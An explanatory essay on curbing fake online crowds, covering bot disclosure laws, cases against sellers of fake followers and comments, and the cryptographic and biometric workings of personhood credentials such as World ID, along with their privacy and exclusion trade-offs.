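Enforcing bot disclosure laws creates problems for anonymous speakers. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo's *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) warns that the state may have to unmask the person behind an account to establish whether it is a bot. An early version of California's 2018 law would have required platforms to act on users' reports of suspected bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that this would cause real people to lose their accounts or be labelled as bots, and legislators removed the requirement.

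Lamplighter could easily be among the 19,600 people the detector in the example flags. She hides her internet address, posts at odd hours after her shifts and writes about little except budgets. The mayor's supporters could also report her as a bot. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect people to use such false accusations to discredit real users. If the platform then asked for her identity card, a law meant to expose bots would make her traceable, and she might prefer to abandon the account.

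A platform can limit the damage by promoting a suspicious account less widely until someone has reviewed it, or by letting people appeal without showing a document. Both cost money, and neither helps her much if the review finishes after the council has voted on the contract.

#### Citizens who use AI to write

Some people who use AI to write are among those most often left out of public debate. A resident who speaks little English might describe the potholes on her street in Vietnamese and post a machine translation. A dyslexic resident might dictate a few rough sentences and ask a chatbot to turn them into a letter. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues accept that AI tools could widen participation in this way if people use them openly and don't impersonate anyone. But Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that these residents would seem less credible if they disclosed their use of AI, even if everything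 they wrote was true.

The European rules treat the two residents differently. The guidelines exempt translation from machine-readable marking, along with corrections that don't change the meaning or style. A substantial rewrite needs the mark, even though the dyslexic resident has no legal duty to label her letter. The guidelines also encourage platforms to detect these marks and tell readers about them, so her letter could be labeled anyway. China is stricter with such users, because anyone who publishes AI-generated text there must declare it.

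Exempting text that a person has reviewed protects both residents, but it also lets a campaign get around the law at little cost, since one worker can approve hundreds of short comments in a day. Legislators could instead regulate the number of accounts, for example by forbidding anyone to run several that pose as different people. This rule would not affect the two residents, whatever software they used, but it would cover an operator who checked every word.

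### Suing the people who sell fake crowds

The best reply to these objections is that a disclosure law can be useful without catching every bot. Most large platforms already ban undisclosed bots in their terms, so a willing platform can remove them without a new law. But a law can also let prosecutors demand a company's invoices or fine a business that sells fake supporters, which a platform's terms can't do.

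American authorities have won cases like this under older laws. Devumi, a Florida company, sold followers, views and likes from bots and sockpuppets, some of which copied real people's names and photographs. In 2019 New York's attorney general settled with the company and described the trade as illegal deception. The Federal Trade Commission then obtained a $2.5 million judgment against Devumi's owner, most of which it suspended because he could not pay.

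A larger case involved the Federal Communications Commission, which in 2017 asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal, whose contractors submitted millions of comments under the names of people who had not agreed to them. Three of the contractors agreed in 2021 to pay a total of $4.4 million. A college student had used software and invented names to submit more than 7 million of the fake comments, arguing against repeal.

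Investigators in these cases could follow payments, contracts and customer records, so they did not have to guess from an account's style whether a person ran it. That avoids the base-rate problem and puts no burden on Lamplighter. Since October 2024, a federal rule has also banned the sale of fake followers and other false signs of social media influence if the seller knows or should know they are fake, but it covers only commercial uses. A clear ban on selling undisclosed political bots would extend the same approach to the paving contract.

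A law requiring bots to disclose themselves would work best against a marketing firm with an office and a bank account in the prosecutor's country. A mayor's allies might hire such a firm, and the threat of a lawsuit could make it refuse the job. A foreign intelligence service would not need such a firm, because it has its own staff.

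## How a credential proves one person without a name

A personhood credential lets someone prove they are a person, so a forum that accepts credentials doesn't have to find undeclared bots. It can give less weight to any account without a credential, rather than work out whether the paving contract's two hundred supporters are software. Lamplighter would need a credential too, but the forum would not learn her name.

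### The two requirements and their origins

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a credential system. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and must either make it expire or check periodically that the original holder still has it. The holder must also have a separate pseudonym at each service, with no way for anyone to link the pseudonyms to each other.

An issuer that gives each person only one credential has to know whom it has already served, but the holder can still use the credential under a pseudonym the issuer has never seen. *Security Without Identification* (Chaum, 1985) explains how with an analogy to envelopes lined with carbon paper. You write all your pseudonyms on a slip and seal it in an envelope whose window shows only the pseudonym you use with one organisation. The organisation stamps the envelope, and the carbon lining transfers the stamp to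 the whole slip. You then move the slip to an envelope with its window in a different place, and the next organisation sees a valid stamp beside a different pseudonym.

To stop people from filling in several slips, Chaum proposed an "is-a-person" organisation that would stamp one slip for each thumbprint. He thought its collection of thumbprints posed little danger because the organisation could not link them to anything. It could not link them to pseudonyms, but the police could still compare them with thumbprints from the scene of a protest.

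Douceur later proved the Sybil result, which explains why some kind of issuer is hard to avoid. Personhood credentials keep a trusted authority but limit what it can learn.

The credentials also rely on AI being unable to appear in person or break well-designed cryptography. "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", Tobin South, one of Adler's co-authors, said in MIT News' *3 Questions*, referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. The issuer need not meet each applicant itself. It can accept a passport, for example, because getting one requires an in-person process.

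### From enrolment to a repeat visit

Adler and colleagues describe the building blocks but leave the choice of design open. In a simple version with the tax office as issuer, Lamplighter would go through four steps:

1. Enrolment: her phone picks a very long random number, *s*, and keeps it secret. It calculates a code from *s* and sends the tax office only the code.
2. Issue: the tax office checks her tax number, notes that she has used it, and adds her code to a list of valid credentials. It need not record which code is hers.
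3. Proof: when she joins the town forum, her phone calculates *n* = H(*s*, town forum). It sends *n* with a proof that she knows the secret behind some code on the list and that she calculated *n* from the same secret.
4. Repeat visit: if anyone tries to open another account with the same *n*, the forum refuses.

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, a slightly different input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the string. Cryptographers call *n* a nullifier. Designs for electronic cash used similar numbers to catch people who spent the same coin twice.

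The proof in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A common illustration uses a ring-shaped tunnel with a locked door at the far end. Lamplighter walks in by the left or right branch while a guard looks away. The guard then names a branch, and she has to come back by it. With a key to the door she can always do this, but someone without a key will be on the wrong side about half the time. A cheat would pass twenty rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts.

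The guard is convinced that she has a key without having seen it. If every key on the tax office's list opens the door, he doesn't learn which one is hers. Her phone can give the same kind of proof with arithmetic, often in a single message.

The proof has to show that she used the same secret for both parts. Otherwise she could use her real secret to show that she was on the list, then make up a new secret for each *n* and open as many accounts as she liked.

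The secret also has to be long and known only to the user. *zk-X509* (2026), a design that builds credentials on existing digital certificates, warns against calculating *n* from a certificate's public key. Banks and government websites already have copies of that key, so any of them could calculate all of a user's values and track her. A nine-digit tax number would also be unsafe, because a computer could quickly try all billion possibilities.

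The issuer must not learn the secret *s* either. In *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a design based on face scans, the enrolment station receives only a hash of *s*. It can detect that somebody has enrolled but cannot calculate the pseudonyms that person will use later.

### One account, one vote and a ban that lasts

Suppose Lamplighter uses her credential on the town forum and on a forum for people with her chronic illness. The results below are invented and shortened:

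| What she does | What her phone puts into H | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the town forum | *s*, town forum | 9f3c | Accepts |
| Tries to open a second account there | *s*, town forum | 9f3c | Refuses |
| Joins the illness forum | *s*, illness forum | 41b7 | Accepts |
| Votes in the town forum's paving poll | *s*, paving poll | c20e | Counts the vote |
| Tries to vote again | *s*, paving poll | c20e | Refuses |
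| Votes in a later poll on parking | *s*, parking poll | 7d15 | Counts the vote |

If the two forums compare their records, they find 9f3c in one and 41b7 in the other, but nothing shows that both belong to the same person. The tax office could contribute every name and code it holds, but it would still need *s* to calculate either value.

This protection depends on H remaining hard to reverse. If someone broke it in twenty years, they could link accounts using records that forums keep today. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not link Chaum's pseudonyms. In *A New Paradigm for Individuals in the Information Age*, published a year before the envelope analogy, he promised that even if all the organisations conspired, they would learn nothing from the pseudonyms about which ones belonged to the same person.

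In the example, the poll has its own value, so the forum can count one vote per credential without learning how Lamplighter voted. A forum could also allow each person three separate accounts by adding a 1, 2 or 3 to the input and refusing any other number.

The same method makes bans last. Someone the forum bans for harassing Lamplighter can get a new email address and hide his internet address, but his credential will still produce the *n* that the forum has blocked. Adler and colleagues consider this one of the main benefits, but warn that it also gives services more power to enforce controversial rules and could hurt users who break a rule by accident. Lamplighter herself could not quietly return under another name if a friend of the mayor ran the forum and banned her.

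A forum could reduce this danger by letting its pseudonyms expire. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a system in which, ideally, each person's pseudonym at a site lasts for a fixed period. If that period were a month, the phone would calculate H(*s*, town forum, March) and then H(*s*, town forum, April). The forum could not use the credential to link her April posts to her March ones, but the harasser's ban would also expire at the end of the month.

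Lost phones create a similar problem. If the tax office lets people enrol again with a new secret, a banned user can claim to have lost his phone and come back with a new *n*. The office can cancel his old code only if it recorded which one was his, and keeping such records means it also knows more about everyone else. Even cancelling the code doesn't restore the ban, because the forum can't tell that the new value belongs to the same man. Backup codes let honest users recover the original secret. An issuer can also make replacements slow or rare, but that is hard on people who really have lost their phones.

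### How an issuer knows that someone is new

The cryptography guarantees one account per credential, and the issuer must make sure each person has only one credential. Adler and colleagues discuss identity documents, biometrics and vouching as the main ways to check this. A fourth way is to require everyone to appear at the same time.

| Check | What it assumes | How someone could get two credentials | Whom it may exclude |
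|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | The state gives each person one record and invents nobody | A second passport or another person's documents | People without official papers |
| Biometrics | The feature is unique and the scanner is honest | A disguise that the search misses | People who scan badly or refuse |
| Vouching | Members know the people they vouch for and tell the truth | Separate circles of friends | Newcomers and isolated people |
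| Simultaneous meetings | Nobody can attend two at once and organisers count honestly | Travel across time zones or a corrupt organiser | People who cannot safely attend |

Government records are the easiest to build on because most states already have them, but about 850 million people have no official identity document. A government that issues credentials could also cheat by adding codes for people who don't exist, whereas South Korea's intelligence service had to recruit real people for its comment campaign. Outsiders could not pick out the false codes because the list of codes contains no names. Comparing the list's length with the adult population might expose a million extra codes but not two hundred.

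Biometric systems compare each new applicant with everyone already enrolled, so false matches become more likely as the system grows. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. With ten million people enrolled, a new applicant would match about ten strangers on average, and the system would refuse nearly everyone. The issuer would have to require closer matches, which would make it easier for somebody in disguise to enrol twice.

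Using a database of faces, Wang and colleagues found that people who deliberately changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 50 would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The design therefore has staff supervise enrolment and limit attempts.

A person can also cheat without a disguise by opening two enrolment sessions at the same moment. Each session searches a database that doesn't yet contain the other enrolment, so both correctly find no match and the person receives two credentials. Wang and colleagues prevent this by cancelling any session if the database has changed since its search.

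Vouching requires no government or scanner, and it can be good evidence that a person exists. It is weaker evidence that she hasn't already joined under another name, because people who know her from work may never meet those who know her from church. Douceur calculated how many names one person can obtain when members do their checks at different times. If a network has 100 honest members and any five can admit a newcomer, one person can be admitted under twenty names by going to twenty separate groups of five. An issuer can look for suspicious patterns in who knows whom, but then it has to collect a record of people's friendships.

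Simultaneous meetings prevent people from registering more than once, because nobody can be in two places at the same time. Mukherjee, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) discuss "pseudonym parties", where organisers in many places register everyone who turns up and give each person one token, without asking for a name. In Douceur's terms, the test is unusually fair because even a rich attacker can attend only one meeting, although he can still pay others to attend.

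Time zones make it hard to hold every party at once, so some people could travel between parties and collect several tokens. Dishonest organisers could invent attendees and fake the video evidence, though witnesses from other parties would make this harder. Having to appear in person may also deter the people who most need to stay anonymous to the state. South warned that travelling to a particular place to prove one is human could be frightening or dangerous in some countries.

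#### What several issuers do to the limit

The limit applies to each issuer separately. If the town forum accepts credentials from the tax office, a bank and a charity, a person who enrols with all three has three secrets and can open three accounts and vote three times in a poll. The mayor's allies would then need 67 people instead of 200 to run 200 accounts.

Adler and colleagues accept this because they consider a single issuer more dangerous. It could set whatever terms it liked, and anyone it refused could not get a credential elsewhere. With several issuers, someone who distrusts one or has lost a credential can go to another issuer. They argue that a limit of three accounts per person is still far more effective against mass deception than a limit of 100.

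A forum can tighten the limit by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used it with another issuer. But some people choose one issuer to avoid another, and they may not want the two to cooperate.

### Location and the Ghost Trilemma

A personhood credential doesn't show that Lamplighter's critics live in the town, unless the issuer serves only residents. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that this kind of gap is hard to close without a central authority. Their "Ghost Trilemma" holds that a fully decentralised system cannot verify all three of these properties at the same time:

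- sentience, by which they mean that the user is a live human
- location, meaning that she is where she claims to be
- uniqueness, meaning that she is not sharing or faking credentials

One practical difficulty is that a system can estimate a device's location from reply times measured in milliseconds, but a person needs seconds to answer a question that tests for humanity. An operator could so leave a phone in the town and have someone abroad answer the question through it. The results also last for different lengths of time, since a person can pass the human and uniqueness tests today and sell the resulting token tomorrow.

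Mukherjee and colleagues also sketch a proof that no system without a central authority can guarantee all three checks. In such a system, many participants have to agree on the result of each check, and some of them may lie. By a well-known theorem in computer science, no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement in finite time if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail.

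This argument is weak as a proof of a trilemma. Its first step assumes that verifying sentience requires agreement, so the argument would rule out verifying sentience even on its own, although the paper elsewhere treats each property as feasible to verify alone. Real networks also routinely reach agreement by assuming that messages arrive within some time limit or by accepting a tiny chance of failure. Mukherjee and colleagues fairly call the trilemma a rule of thumb and their proof sketch incomplete. The argument is still a useful warning to check whom users must trust in a supposedly decentralised system.

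Trust is easier to establish in a small group. Mukherjee and colleagues say that all three checks work at a key-signing party, where people meet in one room, inspect each other's documents and confirm each other's cryptographic keys. To reach more people, they designed a scheme in which a user would receive a code by post and take it to an American chain store, where staff would check her documents and either scan her fingerprint or mark her skin with long-lasting ink. This would make it harder for a foreign operator to pose as a local, but Lamplighter would have to reveal her name and address to a shop assistant.

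### What the proof does not establish

A valid proof shows that someone has access to a secret behind a genuine credential, but not who is typing. Porcelli describes this as a person vouching for a browser, and accepts that a program may be using that browser and that a machine may have written the page. His design deliberately lets people delegate to software within their own limit.

A forum could ban AI-written posts, but the rule would be hard to enforce. Lamplighter's neighbour could prove that he is human, open his one account and let an AI write everything. The forum would have to look for signs such as posts at all hours. Adler and colleagues argue that he would do less damage with one account than with two hundred. For the same reason, they warn against letting people use a credential without limits. Without limits, businesses could pay someone to verify many accounts for bots, much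 as they already pay people fractions of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs.

If each person could have only one account, the mayor's allies would have to find two hundred people willing to sell or lend theirs. Cryptography cannot prevent such a sale. Porcelli notes that people rented out their keys on Idena, an earlier network that had tested all its members at the same time to check that they were human. Requiring the original holder to return regularly would make a sale less useful, but it would also inconvenience honest users.

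The credential doesn't show that a post is honest or unpaid. The mayor can get one as easily as Lamplighter can, and readers might even believe his claims more if the forum displays a "verified human" badge beside them. Adler and colleagues worry that criticism from people without credentials could become easier to dismiss as the work of bots. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to dissidents.

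#### How the holder can still give herself away

The proof hides Lamplighter's name, but her browser still sends the forum an internet address and technical details that may identify her. Porcelli treats the Tor network as the only way to hide the address. A credential could make Tor easier to use, because a forum has less reason to care where a connection comes from if it knows a person is vouching for each visitor.

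Timing can also reveal who she is. If the tax office adds one code at 10:02 and a new account appears on the forum at 10:05, the office and the forum can together make a good guess that the account is hers. Waiting a few days before using the credential would help if many other people enrolled in the meantime.

The size of the group matters for the same reason. A proof that she is one of 40,000 credential holders reveals little, but the forum may also learn which issuer she used. If it was a refugee charity with only six members in the town, the search narrows to six people. Her posts can narrow it further. A dishonest forum could also ask her to upload her identity card to "renew" the credential, and she might not realise that a genuine renewal would never go through the forum.

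The secret *s* is another risk. The same input always produces the same *n*, so anyone who obtains *s* can calculate her value for every forum and poll, including ones she left years ago. If the mayor learned from a friend at the town forum that Lamplighter's value is 9f3c, he could order the five employees who received the memo to calculate their own values in front of him. An employee can deny owning an ordinary pseudonymous account if she has logged out and forgotten the password, but here her phone could still calculate the value that links her to the account. An app could refuse to display these values, but that would not stop someone who could extract *s* from the phone. The employee could delete *s* beforehand, but her accounts would lose their link to the credential and she would have to ask the issuer for a new one.

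## Personhood credentials in use

World ID is by far the largest working system that resembles a personhood credential. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, built it around the Orb, a football-sized camera that photographs people's eyes. World ID's customers mostly want protection from fraud on dating apps and video calls, so there is much more evidence about how people get, sell and lose these credentials than about whether they stop fake political crowds.

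### What the Orb records and who keeps it

To get a World ID, Lamplighter would install the company's app and go to an Orb. The process would then run as follows:

1. The Orb photographs her face and eyes. It also measures heat, among other things, to check that it is looking at a living person and not at a screen.
2. It turns the pictures of her irises into an iris code, a string of numbers that describes their pattern.
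3. Several outside organisations receive encrypted fragments of the code and jointly check whether it matches anybody who has already enrolled.
4. If it matches nobody, she gets her World ID. The Orb sends a signed and encrypted copy of the images to her phone and deletes its own.

Under Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), the company keeps none of this data, and only the user has a copy. That may be true of the photographs, but the outside organisations have to keep fragments of every holder's iris code to compare with those of newcomers.

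Roughly, if one number in her code is 7, one organisation might hold the fragment 52 and another −45. Neither fragment reveals the 7, but the two add up to it. The organisations can do arithmetic on their fragments to find out how similar two codes are without reassembling either code. When the company introduced the current version, the organisations were the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at Berkeley, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The company says the system can make 50 million comparisons a second, enough to check one newcomer against everybody in under a second.

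Wang and colleagues point out that the published protocol assumes the organisations follow the rules and most of them are honest. If enough of them pooled their fragments, they could rebuild the codes. The codes contain no names and would not show where anyone had used a World ID. But someone with the codes and a good photograph of Lamplighter's eyes could find out whether she had enrolled, and she can't change her eyes as she would a stolen password.

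Until 2024, people who enrolled could let the Worldcoin project store their encrypted images, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage*. The company later moved its iris codes into split storage and deleted the old collection, Biometric Update reported.

### Who has a World ID and where it works

About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The project had originally aimed for a billion. Many app users have no credential. In January, just over 17 million of the app's nearly 40 million users had verified themselves, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*. The company opened the app to more than 150 countries in October, but users must still visit an Orb to prove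 they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

Tinder tested World ID in Japan and began extending it to the United States in April, so users could show that a real person was behind a profile. The software companies Okta and Vercel were working on tools to confirm that a human had approved an AI system's actions. In July the World Foundation, which oversees the project, raised $52 million to expand the service across Zoom, Tinder and the electronic signature company Docusign, according to Dina (2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

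Reddit would be a much better test of whether credentials can protect public debate. But Nick Pickles, the company's policy chief, told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in May only that Reddit was "thinking through" how to deal with bots (Bateman and Pickles, *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?*, 2026).

The Zoom service became generally available to businesses on 18 October. It compares the Orb's photograph of a participant's face, a new selfie and frames from the video call, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). If they match, a badge appears beside the participant. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the first firms to adopt the service and will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). No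 bank had signed up as a named customer.

People on a work video call show their faces and usually give their names, and the danger is that a criminal will imitate one of them. On the town forum, Lamplighter hides her face and name, and the danger is that one operator will pose as two hundred residents. Success at Zoom would therefore be little evidence of how well World ID protects anonymous speakers or limits fake crowds.

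### Why regulators intervened

World ID began as Worldcoin, which gave people cryptocurrency for having their eyes scanned. Many of the regulators who acted against it objected to those payments, but some also questioned whether it needed the scans.

| Place and date | What the authority did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | Banned collection for up to three months | Complaints about information, minors and withdrawing consent |
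| Portugal, March 2024 | Suspended collection for 90 days | Similar complaints, particularly about minors |
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Ordered the project to stop scanning | Unnecessary and excessive collection of face and iris images |
| Brazil, January 2025 | Banned payment for scans | Payment could distort consent |
| Indonesia, May 2025 | Suspended the service | Problems with the local operators' registration |
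| Kenya, May 2025 | Ordered deletion and restricted further collection | Invalid consent and no proper risk assessment |
| Philippines, October 2025 | Ordered the project to stop | Tokens amounted to undue influence |
| Spain, February 2026 | Warned the company before a relaunch | Possible breach of data protection law |

The Kenyan judgment gives the most detail about what happened at the Orbs. Agents often installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf, according to Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US)* (2025). The High Court held that consent given for tokens after vague explanations was not free or informed. It also found that the companies had kept collecting data after the regulator told them in June 2022 to restrict it. The court ruled almost three years after that instruction. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, later welcomed the deletion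 of the data.

Spain's 2026 warning addressed the newer design. The company had written that it would reopen in Barcelona, offering subscriptions and other benefits instead of tokens, and that its system made the data anonymous once it left the Orb. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) replied in its *Advertencia* (2026) that the iris code could still count as biometric data because its purpose was to tell one person from everyone else. The agency also doubted that users fully controlled the copy on their phones, because they could access it only through the company's app. It asked for a proper risk assessment, including whether a method without biometrics could do the same job. The warning was not a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law, but the relaunch was postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says*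 (2026).

The dispute over anonymity is hard to settle because checking for duplicates requires a record of the people who have already enrolled. In December 2024 the data protection authority in Bavaria, which then led European supervision of the project, ordered it to let people have their iris codes erased, and the company appealed. If Lamplighter can erase every trace of her enrolment, she can enrol again as a new person, but otherwise an operator that promises to know nothing about her has to keep something derived from her body permanently. An issuer could keep the code only until her credential expires, but data protection law may not allow even that if she withdraws her consent.

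### Other ways to count people

Several other systems do not use the Orb. Each has enrolled far fewer people than World ID, and its weaknesses come from how it checks for duplicates.

| System | How it checks that someone is new | Size | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | Compares irises | 17.9 million in April 2026 | People have sold and shared credentials |
| Humanity Protocol | Scans palms | About 1 million verified in 2025 | It had issued about 9 million IDs |
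| Proof of Humanity | Photo, video, a member's support and public challenges | Far below 1 million | Members may miss duplicates |
| BrightID | Studies who is connected to whom | Far below 1 million | Groups of false members can look genuine |
| Idena | Had everyone solve puzzles at the same time | Far below 1 million | A few operators controlled many accounts |

Proof of Humanity keeps a public list on the Ethereum blockchain. An applicant submits a photograph and a video, an existing member vouches for her, and anybody can challenge the entry. The system depends on members continuing to look for duplicates, and *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) notes that this becomes harder as the list grows. The list also suits Lamplighter badly, because it would show her face beside a blockchain address, and she would have to keep anyone from connecting that address to her posts.

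BrightID analyses a map of connections between users to tell real communities from clusters of false accounts. It requires no document, body scan or central store of personal data. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the personhood credentials paper with Adler, considers networks of this kind the most private approach. But in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, she warns that they are hard to run at scale and may exclude newcomers, dissidents and people with few contacts. Someone who has just fled a repressive government may belong to all three groups.

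British Columbia's Person Credential is based on government records. Residents who hold the province's services card can keep the credential in a phone app, and lawyers were among the first to use it, to access court materials online. Because it contains the holder's legal identity, it is closer to a digital identity card than to a personhood credential, though the holder can choose which details to show.

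Published totals can overstate how many people a credential network has verified. According to DiResta, Humanity Protocol's founder admitted in audio leaked in 2025 that the network had verified only about one million of the roughly nine million IDs it had issued. A forum that treated all nine million as verified people would have been wrong about most of them, however good the cryptography was.

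### Selling and renting credentials

People started selling World IDs before the project had formally launched. In May 2023 the press reported that sellers in China were offering IDs enrolled in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for $30 or less. The company acknowledged several hundred cases in which people had enrolled and then passed their credential to someone else. In 2024 police in Singapore investigated seven people over a suspected trade in Worldcoin accounts and tokens.

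A World ID also gave its holder a claim to tokens, so the 2023 price may reflect what buyers expected to earn from the tokens. It doesn't show what an influence campaign would pay today. Still, paying people to enrol attracts those who need money, and they have the most reason to sell their IDs.

Pickles confirmed that people had tried to share World IDs, and said that the company now had protections on the phone and across the network. One protection compares a new selfie with the Orb's photograph, so a buyer needs the seller's face at each check. A willing seller can keep coming back, though, so a credential is much easier to lend when a service requires a selfie once a month than when it requires one before every vote.

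The most thorough evidence on rental comes from Idena. *Compressed to 0*, a 2024 paper by Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman, analysed the network's records and found that by 2022 about two dozen operators controlled around 40% of its accounts and nearly half of its rewards. Most of the accounts had a real person behind them, and the operators paid those people to pass the tests. Idena had therefore counted humans, as promised, but a vote there would have measured the operators' wishes.

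Idena's members earned cryptocurrency, so its operators could cover their costs from the rewards. The mayor's allies could not, but they might not have to pay much in a town where many people may depend on the council for work.

#### Pressure and theft

There is less evidence of people being forced to hand over a credential. An abusive partner or an employer could demand one, and a forum would receive only a valid proof. The Kenyan case shows a milder problem, in which people enrolled without understanding what they had agreed to. Employers who put Orbs in their offices may create another problem, because staff could in principle refuse to enrol, but someone on probation may not feel able to. If Lamplighter's council had an Orb in the town hall, her managers could see who used it, though not what she later did with her World ID.

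Theft has so far affected the system's operators more visibly than its users. In 2023 *TechCrunch* reported that hackers had used malware to steal several Orb operators' passwords. The company said the hackers had not accessed any users' personal data. Someone who steals a user's phone still has to get past its lock and, if a service requires one, a selfie check.

### People who cannot get one

Like other biometric checks, an iris check can mistake a newcomer for somebody already enrolled and refuse her. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* cites studies suggesting that alcohol, which widens the pupils, may stop a scanner from recognising someone, and adds that eye disorders may reduce accuracy. Failing to recognise someone who has already enrolled could let her enrol twice. Eye disorders can also stop the camera from getting a usable image,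 which leaves the person unable to enrol.

Biometric checks don't work for everyone. As DiResta notes, manual work can wear away fingerprints, ageing can make face recognition less reliable, and some people have no eyes or hands. Errors in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, have reportedly kept people from food rations and welfare payments to which they were entitled. Being unable to post on a forum is less urgent than going hungry, but both happen when a service makes one check compulsory and has no good alternative for people who fail it.

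World ID does not require identity papers, which helps people who have none, but users need a suitable phone and an Orb within reach. Only about 6% of its holders were in North America in the spring of 2026, so an American town that required World ID on its forum would have excluded almost everyone at first.

#### How many people would want one

Many people who could get a credential may not want one for social media. In November 2025, DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University surveyed Americans, and more than 75% said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% said they would for social media. Respondents were worried about scams and manipulation, but also about surveillance and data breaches.

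Surveys predict behaviour imperfectly, and people might accept a credential once their friends had one. But suppose the town forum has 1,000 real members and 200 fake ones, and a quarter of the real members get credentials. If the forum counts only their votes, it excludes the 200 fake members but also 750 real ones. The remaining 250 may not represent the membership, because people who fear the mayor have more reason to avoid enrolling than people who admire him.

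### Who decides who counts as a person

The main political objection to personhood credentials is that their issuers could come to decide who may speak. If a forum requires a credential, the issuer can exclude people from it without ever reading a post. China already shows how a state could shut people out by controlling phone numbers or logins. A private issuer could do something similar by rejecting applicants or cancelling their credentials.

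This objection applies to World ID because a small group has had so much influence over it. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) criticises the project for being controlled by its initial team, developers and foundation, and for giving the team and investors 25% of the tokens meant to support shared governance. Altman also has a conflict of interest because he runs OpenAI, which makes some of the software that has created demand for proof of being human, though this does not show that the company behind World ID has ever refused anyone for political reasons.

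Personhood credentials could exclude people even if the issuer had no bad intentions. To protect people, Spain's regulator delayed World ID's relaunch and Kenya's High Court restricted its data collection, but residents who wanted to enrol lost the chance. If local forums had depended on World ID, these decisions would have kept new members out of public debate.

Supporters of credentials have three main replies, the most important of which is that there should be several issuers of different kinds. DiResta argues that no single document, body scan, network or device should be the only way to be recognised. This is a good answer to the danger of exclusion. It allows each person a few extra accounts, but that is a small drawback compared with giving one issuer a veto over who is recognised.

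Another reply is to keep credentials optional, but optional identifiers tend to spread. The American Social Security number began in 1936 as a way to record contributions to a pension scheme, and the paper card was labelled as not for identification. A presidential order in 1943 told federal agencies to use the number in new systems that needed to identify people, the tax authority adopted it in 1962, and from 1970 banks had to collect it. DiResta uses this history to argue that a useful credential rarely keeps to its original purpose. Even if credentials stayed optional, a forum could let everybody post but show posts from people without credentials to almost nobody, which would make the choice mean very little.

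Supporters also propose laws that would forbid issuers to refuse people for their opinions, require a reason and a quick appeal when an issuer cancels a credential, and stop services from demanding one where they don't need it. Estonia already lets citizens see who has looked at their official data, and a new law in Utah gives people control over each disclosure from their digital identity. Such rules would restrain a company in a country with working courts, but they would do little against a government that wanted to use credentials to silence its critics, because it could change or ignore the law. It is therefore better to judge a design by how it would work under the worst plausible government than by how it works under the present one.

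### What is known about political manipulation

The published accounts of World ID's 2026 launches describe customers, sign-ups and funding, but none of those from Axios, Torpey or Nusca reports a measured effect on political manipulation. The services involved were also poor places to look for one. Tinder and Zoom might be able to measure a fall in fake profiles or fraud, but neither hosts the kind of debate in which two hundred fake residents could discourage a mayor's critics.

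Pickles claims less than supporters sometimes hope for. Asked about a future in which every human has a World ID, he said that users would know they were dealing with real people, some of whom would still do bad things. He expected platforms to shift the effort they now spend on fake accounts to dealing with those people. That is plausible, but Idena's operators paid real people, and finding the operators required analyzing the whole network's records.

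A large news site could test the idea fairly directly. Researchers have used six years of Naver's comments to find threads with signs of coordinated voting. A site could introduce credentials in only some sections, compare how often those signs appeared in sections with and without them, and count the genuine commenters who left. It would also have to look for rented credentials, because a campaign that paid two hundred real people to vote might look less coordinated than one that ran two hundred bots.

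## Age checks and digital identity wallets

A forum can choose whether to accept personhood credentials, but a growing number of governments require platforms to find out how old their users are. Legislators want these laws to protect children, but the laws also affect adults like Lamplighter, because a platform that must keep out everyone under 16 has to either check every user's age or guess who is a child.

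In August 2026, France's Conseil constitutionnel struck down a ban on social media for under-15s (*Décision n° 2026-911 DC*, 2026). The judges mainly objected that the ban covered services with no established risk to children and gave parents no say. But they also found that such a ban forces adults to prove their age, and that parliament had set no conditions or limits on how they must do so.

### Where the law stands

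Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms may not make a government document the only way to prove an age. They can estimate ages from account activity and check only the people who seem young. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), has concentrated on ten platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and X.

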